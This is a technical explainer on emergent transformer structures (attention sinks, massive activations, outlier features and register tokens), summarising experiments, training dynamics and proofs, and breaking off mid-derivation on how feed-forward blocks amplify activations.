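# Undesigned structures that trained models depend on: attention sinks, massive activations, outlier features and register tokens

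## What these structures are and how a transformer works

Attention sinks, massive activations, outlier features and register tokens are structures inside transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all large language models. The first three appear during training without anyone designing them, and the trained network depends on them. Engineers deliberately added register tokens to vision models after finding that some of these models were already using patches of plain background for the same purpose.

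Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, works on tokens (words or pieces of words). Like other language models, it represents each token, at every layer, as a long list of numbers. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed it short sentences and examined the roughly 40,000 numbers in a middle layer. Their median size was about 0.2, but up to four were far larger, with the largest near 2,000, or 10,000 times the median. These large values were on the first token of the text and on the first full stop or line break.

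The first token also draws a great deal of attention, the operation through which one token takes in information from others. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token. In that model it is a BOS token, a dummy that marks the beginning of a sequence, but nearly any token works in that position. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama 2 13B over a whole book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 5,158. It was 5.40 when they reserved four of those places for the book's first four tokens, and 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the meaning of the opening words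 can have mattered little.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect with the sink ratio, the share of attention heads (the separate units that each compute attention) whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, here 30%. For Llama 3 8B, the ratio was 99% on ordinary text and 91% on random strings of tokens. It fell to zero when the input was a single repeated token, because then every position has the same vector and none stands out. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports sinks at the first position even in models without a BOS token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes both sinks and massive activations as present across modern model families.

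### Four structures, two of them easy to confuse

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Each position in the list is called a channel, and channel 1415 of one token corresponds to channel 1415 of every other. The structures differ mainly in which tokens and channels they involve.

Two of these structures drew attention because they caused practical problems. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) reported oversized channels in BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that a handful of oversized channels ruined the precision of everything else when large language models were stored in fewer bits. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated odd spots in the attention maps of vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat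 each patch as a token. About 2% of the patches, mostly in featureless background, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These oversized vectors disappeared when the researchers trained models with a few extra tokens that corresponded to no part of the image.

| Structure | Where it sits | Tokens and channels | First description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | Attention weights, beyond the first few layers | Usually the first token, sometimes punctuation or words such as "and" | 2019, as "null attention" or "no-op"; Xiao and colleagues coined the present name in 2023 |
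| Massive activation | The vectors that pass from layer to layer, in the middle layers | A few channels of a few tokens | 2024, Sun and colleagues |
| Outlier feature | The same vectors, in most or all layers | A few fixed channels, on nearly all tokens | 2021 in BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues; 2022 in larger models, Dettmers and colleagues |
| Register token | The input of a vision transformer | A few added tokens, which take over from background patches | 2020 for translation, as memory tokens; 2023 for vision, Darcet and colleagues |

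Older papers often don't distinguish massive activations from outlier features. In a grid with one row per token and one column per channel, a massive activation is a single cell and an outlier feature is a whole column. Dettmers and colleagues counted a channel as an outlier feature if its values reached 6.0 in at least a quarter of the layers and on at least 6% of tokens. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such values per sequence, all in six channels, affecting about three quarters of token positions. These values were up to 20 times as large as those in other channels. Sun and colleagues defined a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and around 1,000 times the median. Using a version of the Dettmers criterion, they also found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B. None of these shared a channel with a massive activation.

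Outlier features and massive activations can occur in the same channel. In Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of four recent models compared in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), channel 1423 is large on most tokens and exceeds 1,000 on the first. Models with modified attention mechanisms provide better evidence that the two are distinct. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned parameters that do the job of a sink, and its real tokens carry neither sinks nor massive activations. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies the output of attention by a learned, input-dependent factor. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a head does not need a sink because the gate can shut it off. Qwen3-Next's sinks are weak, and its largest activation is only 38.5. Yet both models still have outlier features.

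Papers use different names for these structures. Qiu and colleagues call outlier features "residual sinks". *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) calls them "normal outliers", to distinguish them from "massive" ones, and finds both in diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. BERT's outliers are hard to classify. Qiu and colleagues hold that they largely correspond to massive activations, but Kovaleva and colleagues measured abnormally large values in those channels on up to 95% of tokens, which looks much more like an outlier feature.

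### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models share one basic design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out for the Llama family. A lookup table supplies a starting vector $\mathbf{h}$ for each token, with $d$ channels. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks (64 in Llama 2 7B), which alternate between attention blocks and feed-forward blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it:

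$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}))$$

This running vector is the residual stream. Since blocks only add to it, a huge value from an early block remains until a later block adds a large value of the opposite sign to cancel it. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear at layer 2 of 32 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

No block reads the residual stream raw. RMSNorm first divides the vector by its root-mean-square size:

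$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{h}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{h})} \odot \mathbf{g}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is a learned gain, one number per channel, and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel. RMSNorm divides every channel by the same root-mean-square, so one very large channel leaves very little of the rest of the token's vector. For example, if a vector has 4,096 channels, all at 0.2, the root-mean-square is 0.2 and every channel comes out at 1, ignoring the gain. If one channel is raised to 2,000, the root-mean-square rises to about 31, that channel comes out at 64, and each of the other 4,095 comes out at about 0.006.

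Attention blocks are the only place where information moves between tokens. Each contains many heads; Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 in all. A head converts the normalised vector of token $i$ into three shorter ones, a query $\mathbf{q}_i$, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. How well the query of one token matches the key of another determines a weight, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

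$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{w \le i} \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_w / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The fraction is the softmax function. Its weights are always positive and always sum to one, so even where no earlier token has anything useful for a head, the full weight has to go somewhere. Xiao and colleagues trace attention sinks to this rule. If the weight goes to a token whose value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which amounts to a no-op.

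Both sums stop at token $i$ because of the causal mask, which hides each next token from the model while it trains to predict that token. Every later token can draw on the first token, but the first can draw only on itself, so its vector never depends on the rest of the text. BERT has no causal mask, and its sinks form on separator markers and full stops; in vision transformers they form on background patches, as Su, Zhang and colleagues report in *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey of more than 200 studies.

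The feed-forward block handles each token separately. Writing $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ for the normalised vector, the usual version computes

$$\mathbf{p} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}\,\tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{p}) \odot \mathbf{r}\big)$$

in which the three $\mathbf{W}$s are learned matrices and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones towards zero. The block multiplies two quantities that both come from the same input. When both are large the product is very large, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* identifies this multiplication as the main source of massive activations.

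After the last block the model converts each token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Training lowers the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually follows. (Perplexity is the exponential of this loss.) The standard optimiser for the job is AdamW, which updates each parameter $\theta_k$ by

$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\left(\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{s_k} + \epsilon} + \lambda\theta_k\right)$$

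where $m_k$ is a running average of that parameter's gradient, $s_k$ a running average of the gradient's square, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ a weight decay that pulls parameters towards zero. What matters here is the subscript. AdamW scales the step of each parameter separately, by that parameter's own history, and takes no account of how parameters vary together. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, call this kind of scaling "diagonal" and link it, at large learning rates, to the growth of outlier features.

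### Load-bearing structures, and two ways to test for them

A structure in a trained model is load-bearing if removing it damages performance far more than its designed function, if any, would explain. Researchers check this with a removal test, in which they delete or alter the structure in a finished model and measure the damage. Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear and left the rest of the computation unchanged. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, roughly what guessing would give. Accuracy did not drop when they zeroed the same number of median-sized values, or when they set the massive activations to their average values. The second result means that the model depends on these activations being present but hardly uses them to carry information about the text.

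In a replacement test, researchers train a model whose design supplies the suspected function directly, and check whether the structure still forms. Sun and colleagues suspected that massive activations give attention a constant bias, so they trained a version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, with one extra learned key and value in every head. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and formed no massive activations.

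The first test, removal, can show that a trained model depends on a structure, but not that every good model needs it. The model's other parameters were trained with the structure in place, so removing it gives them inputs they were never trained on. The damage may come only from that mismatch.

Barbero and colleagues found that a trained model can depend on a BOS token even though a model trained without one performs about as well. They trained small language models of about 120 million parameters, some with a BOS token fixed at the start of every training sequence and some without. A model trained with the fixed token had a loss of 2.69, which rose to 7.56 when they left the token out at test time. A model trained without it reached 2.70 on text without the token. This second model still formed a sink on whatever token came first, in 65% of its heads, so the experiment doesn't show that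 a model can do without a sink.

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outlier channels either before or after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Disabling them after fine-tuning lowered task scores by up to 44 points, compared with less than 3 points when they were disabled before it. Brief fine-tuning was therefore enough for the rest of the network to compensate.

Replacement tests can also mislead. If the structure still forms, the researchers may have supplied the wrong replacement. For example, massive activations still developed when Sun and colleagues gave GPT-2 only an extra token at the start of its input, instead of the extra key and value. A result from a small GPT-2 may also not hold for a model a thousand times larger. And if the structure disappears without hurting performance, the model may still need what it provided. The modified GPT-2 has no massive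 activations, but it has a constant bias in every attention head, which may meet the same need.

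## Attention sinks and what attention heads use them for

The modified GPT-2 may need the constant bias because softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no token is relevant to that head. Suppose a head has learned to copy information from an earlier opening bracket. In a sentence without one, its output would be a blend of unrelated tokens, which the residual stream would carry into every later layer. If the head instead puts most of its attention on a sink whose value vector is close to zero, its output is close to zero too.

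### How a sink turns a head off

The softmax acts on the score $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, which researchers call a logit. If the sink has logit $s$ and each of $n$ other keys has logit 0, the sink's weight is

$$\alpha_{\text{sink}} = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n}$$

If 999 other keys each have a logit of 0, a sink with a logit of 10 receives 22,026/23,025 of the attention weight, or about 96%. A sink with a logit of 5 receives 148/1,147, or about 13%. If the sink's value vector is zero, the head's output is 4% of the average of the other value vectors in the first case and 87% in the second, so a sink with half the logit reduces the output only slightly. With 99,999 other keys, a sink with a logit of 10 receives only 18% of the weight. To keep the same share, the sink's logit must increase by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in the number of other keys.

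The head can still attend to an ordinary key that matches the query. If one of the 999 gets a logit of 15, it receives more than 99% of the weight and the sink receives less than 1%. The sink's logit therefore acts as a threshold that a matching key must exceed to receive more weight than the sink.

In trained models this threshold is close to constant. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) added 128 random tokens, one at a time, to the end of a short prompt for OLMo 7B, an open language model. In layer 24, these tokens' logits with the first token varied far less than their logits with ordinary words.

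A sink also needs a small value vector, and Gu and colleagues found one in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's key and value vectors are both unusually short. The token's logit is still high because its key points in nearly the same direction as most other tokens' queries, and a dot product depends on direction as well as length. Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a "key bias", which adds a fixed amount to one position's logit and contributes nothing to the output.

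They then tested the idea on small models of about 60 million parameters. They first gave every head an extra learned key with its value fixed at zero. 73% of heads formed a sink on the extra key, none formed one on the first token, and the loss stayed within 0.01 of its earlier level. Next they fixed the extra key's value at a nonzero vector and increased that vector's length. At a length of 20, only 1.5% of heads still used the extra key, while 26% had gone back to the first token. This is good evidence for the no-op account, because only the amount the extra key added to the output had changed.

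### Two heads that switch on and off

Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the BOS token. In their example, the BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore writes a large update after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere, much like an if-else statement.

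One head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to various tokens in code from GitHub, but puts most of its attention on the first token in Wikipedia articles. When Guo and colleagues set this head's output to zero, the loss rose sharply on code and barely changed on Wikipedia. This is stronger evidence than an attention map that the head does little on Wikipedia, because a head with most of its weight on a sink could still do something important with the rest.

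Both teams chose heads whose behaviour is easy to describe. According to Guo and colleagues, many other heads in Llama 2 also switch with the context, but under conditions that are harder to describe. It isn't clear how common switching by subject is. Gu and colleagues measured the sink ratio on 17 kinds of text and found almost no difference between them. Either few heads switch between kinds of text, or about as many switch off as switch on.

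### How sinks form during training

In 2024, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models for 20,000 steps, and sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then strengthened. At low learning rates, sinks appeared later and were weaker, and they disappeared when the researchers cut the training data far enough. The choice of first token hardly mattered. Replacing the first token of every training sequence with a random one raised the sink ratio from 18% to 27%. When the first two tokens were both random, the sink mostly moved to the second.

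Guo and colleagues reproduced the process in a model small enough to analyse. Each training sequence is a BOS token followed by single characters. A fixed table of probabilities, estimated from Shakespeare, usually determines the next character. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character instead copies the one before the trigger. A one-layer transformer learned to use its feed-forward block for the table and its attention head for the copying. The head attended to the BOS token on the other 61 characters, which required no copying.

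Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after about 1,000 steps, but the sink went on growing. Guo and colleagues explain this by two effects that feed each other. Suppose first that the BOS token's value vector is small. Moving weight from ordinary tokens to the BOS token then removes noise from the output, so training raises the sink's logit $s$. As the noise fades, so does the pressure to raise $s$ further:

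$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto e^{-2s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

This growth slows down but never stops. If $s$ is already large, nearly all of the BOS token's value vector enters the output after every ordinary character, where it can only do harm, so training shrinks it. A smaller value vector makes the sink more useful, so the two changes reinforce each other. They proved each half of this cycle while holding the other quantity fixed. The pattern in OLMo 7B was similar. Attention to the first token and to full stops in layer 24 rose quickly to over 90%, and the value vectors of these tokens shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

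If the sum-to-one rule is the cause, sinks should not form without it. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each logit into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so all the weights can be close to zero at once. The sink ratio fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again added up to one, the ratio was 30%. In a model with a billion parameters, sigmoid attention without the division cut the ratio from 45% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. That was the largest model they trained themselves, and it is small by current standards. Later designs have mostly kept the softmax and added a gate after it.

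### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments show what training tends to produce, but they can't rule out a softmax model that performs the same task without a sink, perhaps one that training never finds. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that no such model exists for one simple task.

The task imitates the on-off behaviour of the heads in Gemma and Llama. Each sequence has a BOS token, one trigger token at a random position $j$, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Three channels of each vector $\mathbf{x}^{(i)}$ mark which kind of token it is. At least two more channels hold its content, which is random for every token except BOS. At the trigger, the model has to output the mean of all tokens so far, leaving out BOS. Everywhere else it has to output zero:

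$$\mathbf{y}^{(j)} = \frac{1}{j-1}\sum_{k=2}^{j}\mathbf{x}^{(k)}, \qquad \mathbf{y}^{(i)} = \mathbf{0} \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}(f)$ of a model $f$ is its worst error at any position on any input. Theorem 1 concerns a single attention layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta > 0$ such that

$$\mathcal{L}(f) \le \eta \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pr\big(\alpha_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \text{ for every } i \neq j\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

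A model that does the task well enough must give almost all its attention to the BOS token at every position except the trigger, on almost every input.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a good model often gives a sizable share of its attention weight to some ordinary token at a position where the output should be zero. The output can stay near zero only if that token's value vector is near zero. Because content is random, this must hold for many tokens, including some pair $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ that differ clearly in just one content channel.

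When $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ are each placed between a BOS token and the same trigger $\mathbf{t}$, the correct outputs at the trigger differ by $\frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}')$. But the model gives both $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ value vectors close to zero. The BOS token's value vector is also close to zero, because that token can attend only to itself and must output zero. This leaves only the trigger's value vector, so the model's two outputs can differ only along that direction. With at least two content channels, $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ can be chosen to differ in another direction, where the model's outputs are nearly the same but the correct outputs are not. This contradicts the assumption that the model was accurate.

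Theorem 2 extends the result to a stack of $D$ attention layers, with a weaker conclusion. If the loss is low enough and the trigger is not directly after the BOS token, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ there is some layer $d$ and some position $i$ that is neither the BOS token nor the trigger, with $\alpha^{(d)}_{i,1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon$.

Theorem 3 is the counterexample. ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and does not make the weights sum to one:

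$$\alpha_{i,k} = \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{score}_{i,k})}{\max(i-1,\,1)}$$

The query and key matrices can be chosen so that the score is 1 when $i$ is the trigger and $k$ is any token other than BOS, and 0 for every other pair. The trigger then gives a weight of $1/(j-1)$ to each token it should average, which produces the exact mean. At all other positions, the weights and the output are zero. This model has zero loss and never attends to the BOS token. Dividing by position makes averaging slightly easier for ReLU attention, but Ran-Milo notes that the division would be unnecessary in a version of the task that used sums instead of means.

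The trained models were consistent with the theorems. On sequences of 16 tokens, a softmax head put nearly all its weight on the BOS token wherever there was no trigger, while a ReLU head reached similar accuracy with almost no weight on that token. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads each, at least one head had no sink.

The theorems are much narrower than the paper's title suggests. The task is synthetic, and nobody has shown which language model tasks share its structure. Theorem 2 guarantees a sink only at some layer and some position, which is much weaker than what is observed in Llama 3 8B, where 99% of heads have one. The theorem also covers only models made of attention layers, without feed-forward blocks between them.

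Whether a head needs a sink also depends on how unpredictable the content is. In the simplified model that Guo and colleagues analysed, some perfect solutions have no strong sink. Their analysis fixes the number of each character in the text, so the head's unwanted output is always the same and a constant value vector on the BOS token can cancel it. In real text and in Ran-Milo's task, the tokens vary, so the unwanted output changes and a constant vector can't cancel it.

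### No-ops, over-mixing and nearby text

The no-op account describes what one head does on one input. It doesn't explain why so many heads in large models have sinks, or why the number varies with a model's size and training. Researchers have proposed two further functions: preventing tokens from becoming too alike, and favouring nearby text.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) explains the first by comparing transformers with graph neural networks, which pass information between the linked points of a network. After enough rounds of averaging with their neighbours, all the points end up with nearly the same vector. Attention also averages vectors, so repeated attention pulls the tokens' vectors together, although residual connections and normalisation slow this down. A related problem is that later tokens have to fit more text into a vector of the same length.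 If two long prompts differ only in their last token, their final vectors, which the model uses to predict the next token, can be almost identical.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks hold this over-mixing back. They measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input alters token $j$ after $L$ layers, and derive an upper limit:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_j^{(L)}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_i^{(0)}}\right\| \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}_{k_1,i}$$

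Here $C$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change, and each $\bar{\alpha}$ is the sum of the attention weights of all heads, plus a term for the residual connection. The sum runs over every path that information can take from $i$ to $j$ through the layers. No path from a later token passes through the first token, because the first token cannot attend to later ones. Attention weight on the sink therefore adds nothing to these paths. If 80% of the heads' attention goes to the sink, each step between two other tokens keeps only a fifth of the weight, and a path with three such steps keeps 1/125. This is only an upper bound on the effect, and the derivation ignores how changing a token alters the attention weights.

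Their experiment on Gemma 7B points to the same conclusion. They changed one word of a prompt, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. It spread much further when they left out the BOS token. This result is hard to interpret because part of the difference may come from the mismatch that affects any removal test.

Evidence from differently trained models avoids this problem. On the over-mixing account, sinks should be more common in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same total number of tokens, varying only the sequence length. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token sequences and became much more common as the sequences got longer. Across the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give the first token more than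 80% of their attention is 46% in the 8B model (32 layers), 73% in the 70B model (80 layers) and 78% in the 405B model (126 layers). This increase is consistent with the over-mixing account, although the three models differ in much more than depth.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues propose that sinks help with short-range prediction. They observed that heads with sinks attend mainly to tokens close to the current one, and they suggest that the sink reduces the influence of distant text. A sink takes the same proportion of weight from near and distant tokens, so it can't change the balance between them. But when no nearby token matches, it can take weight that would otherwise be spread across many distant tokens. On that reading, the short-range explanation is a special case of the no-op explanation.

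To test what attention sinks depend on, Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one setting at a time. In the context-length runs, they changed which positions in a sequence counted towards the training loss.

| Setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% |
| Head dimension 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% |
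| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% |
| Head dimension 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% |
| Head dimension 128 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Loss on positions 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| Loss on positions 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
| Loss on positions 1 to 4,096 (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| Loss on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| Loss on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| Loss on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
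| Loss on positions 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

According to Sun and colleagues, head dimension (the number of entries in each query and key vector) affects sinks because a sink's key has to point well away from all the other keys, and a vector with few entries leaves too little room for that. Larger heads also give the model more attention capacity overall, but this can't be the whole reason, because the ratio still varied when Sun and colleagues kept the total capacity constant. It was 11.0% with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 46.0% with 32 heads of dimension 128.

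This result concerns whether a model can build sinks and gives little information about what they are for. Cases where a head has nothing to fetch are presumably as common for heads of dimension 8 as for larger ones. If so, the small-headed models needed a no-op just as much but had no good way to implement one, which may partly explain their worse perplexity. A low sink ratio therefore doesn't show that a model has no use for sinks.

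The context-length runs give more direct evidence about what sinks do. When short contexts stayed in the loss, training on longer sequences had little effect on the sink ratio, which stayed between 42% and 46%. When the loss excluded the first 1,024 or more positions, the ratio fell to 13.0% or lower in all four runs, and in most of them perplexity did not get worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks result largely from learning to predict from short contexts.

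That conclusion has a serious problem, because every sink ratio comes from inputs of 64 tokens. The four models trained without short contexts never had to predict anything at those positions, so the measurement doesn't show what their heads do at position 3,000, where they were trained to predict. These models may form sinks there as often as any other model.

The two sets of context-length experiments also conflict. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks after training on 128-token contexts, which is odd if sinks exist to help with short contexts. Sun and colleagues found no real increase in sinks between context lengths of 256 and 4,096 tokens, although we would expect one if sinks exist to prevent over-mixing in long contexts. The models differ in size by a factor of about 60, and no one has yet run the same experiment at both scales.

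The no-op account has the best support of the three. The evidence comes from direct tests of single heads and from the finding that heads stopped attending to the extra key once its value grew. The account also fits another result from the 7B models, where sinks almost vanished once each head had its own input-dependent gate. The over-mixing account is compatible with it and may still explain why a deep model benefits from having many heads that do nothing. Lee considers it an open question what sinks are good for.

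### Different models build sinks in different ways

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to particular parameters. GPT-2 adds a learned constant, the query bias $\mathbf{b}_Q$, to every query in a head. This adds $\mathbf{b}_Q \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$ to the logit of each key $\mathbf{k}_j$, whichever token the query comes from. This term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

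The bonus starts with the learned vector that GPT-2 adds to each token to mark its position. The first layer's feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with extreme values, called massive activations, in three channels. In later layers, the key matrices convert these three channels into a key that points in the same direction as the query bias.

To check each step, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered the model while it processed 300 short samples of prose, mathematics and code. In the unaltered model, later tokens gave 56% of their attention to position 1, averaged over most layers. Replacing the first position vector with the second cut this to 2%, while erasing the first token's identity left it at 56%. Swapping the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 after the first feed-forward block cut it to 4%, but swapping the raw position vectors at the same point changed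 almost nothing. Removing the query bias cut it to 25%. Zeroing the parts of the key matrices that read the three extreme channels cut it to 37%, while doing the same for three random channels left it unchanged.

None of these parts is necessary for sinks in general. Many models have no query bias and still form them. Gu and colleagues trained a model with no position signal at all, and its sink ratio was 20%, slightly higher than that of their standard model. When Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block of their 7B model with attention, the ratio rose to 74%. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that sinks must form in other ways in other models, but they did not trace any of these. Even in GPT-2 something else contributes, because a weaker sink remains when the query bias is removed.

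If they are right, a repair that removes the sink from a trained GPT-2 may do nothing for a Llama model. Leaving one of these parts out of a new design may not help either, since a sink can form during training from the remaining parts. They lean toward the view that a structure which keeps forming by different routes must be useful, though they make no firm claim about its function. A shared cause would explain the pattern equally well. Sinks in BERT and vision transformers rule out the causal mask as the only cause, but those models, GPT-2 and the Llama family all have attention weights that must sum to one.

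## How massive activations form and how they create sinks

The sink in GPT-2 depends on extreme values in three channels of the first token's vector, and most other language models have similar values. Sun, Chen and colleagues first described them systematically in 2024 and named them massive activations. Earlier papers had reported isolated cases. In 2021, for example, Timkey and van Schijndel reported that some channels in GPT-2's late layers reached about 3,000.

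Any explanation of massive activations has to account for how regular they are. In Llama 2 7B, they always appear in channels 1415 and 2533. Over 100 long texts, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, only the first token has them. In Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, various punctuation marks and words with little meaning, such as "and" or "of", also have them. A token with massive activations is called a spike token.

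### Rise, plateau and fall

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tracked the three largest channels of the residual stream from block to block in Llama and Qwen models. Their values rise abruptly in one or two early blocks, stay level through the middle of the network and fall abruptly near the end. The table counts blocks from the input, so odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward.

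| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that add the values | Blocks that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In all six models, a feed-forward block adds the values. Before that block, the first token's channels are about as large as any other token's. The values then plateau because blocks only add to the residual stream, and the middle blocks add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same channels. Near the end, one or more blocks add values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the channels to normal. Without this cancellation, the last RMSNorm would shrink everything else in the first token's vector, and the model would predict nearly the same second token for every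 text.

Some models depart from this pattern. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that massive activations build up in more than one stage in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with long vectors, and the network shrinks all of them except the BOS token's. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that combine ordinary attention layers with linear attention, a variant that needs less compute. In these models, the sink tokens rank lower by activation size, and the token with the largest activation changes more often between layers.

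### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

A feed-forward block in the Llama family has thousands of hidden units. Unit $j$ has one row of weights $\mathbf{g}_j$ in $\mathbf{W}_{\text{gate}}$ and another, $\mathbf{u}_j$, in $\mathbf{W}_{\text{up}}$. It multiplies $\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})$ by $\mathbf{u}_j \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, and $\mathbf{W}_{\text{down}}$ adds the product to output channel $k$ with weight $w_{kj}$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, for spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU passes the gate values almost unchanged. Leaving SiLU out gives

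$$y_k \approx \sum_j w_{kj}\,(\mathbf{g}_j \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}})(\mathbf{u}_j \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top \mathbf{U}_k \tilde{\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \mathbf{U}_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,\mathbf{g}_j \mathbf{u}_j^\top$$

This is a quadratic form: every term multiplies two entries of the input, so doubling the input quadruples the output. Only the symmetric part, $\mathbf{S}_k = \frac{1}{2}(\mathbf{U}_k + \mathbf{U}_k^\top)$, affects the result, because the remainder always contributes zero. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $\mathbf{s}_m$, directions that it only stretches, each by a factor $\lambda_m$ called the eigenvalue. The output is therefore a weighted sum of squares:

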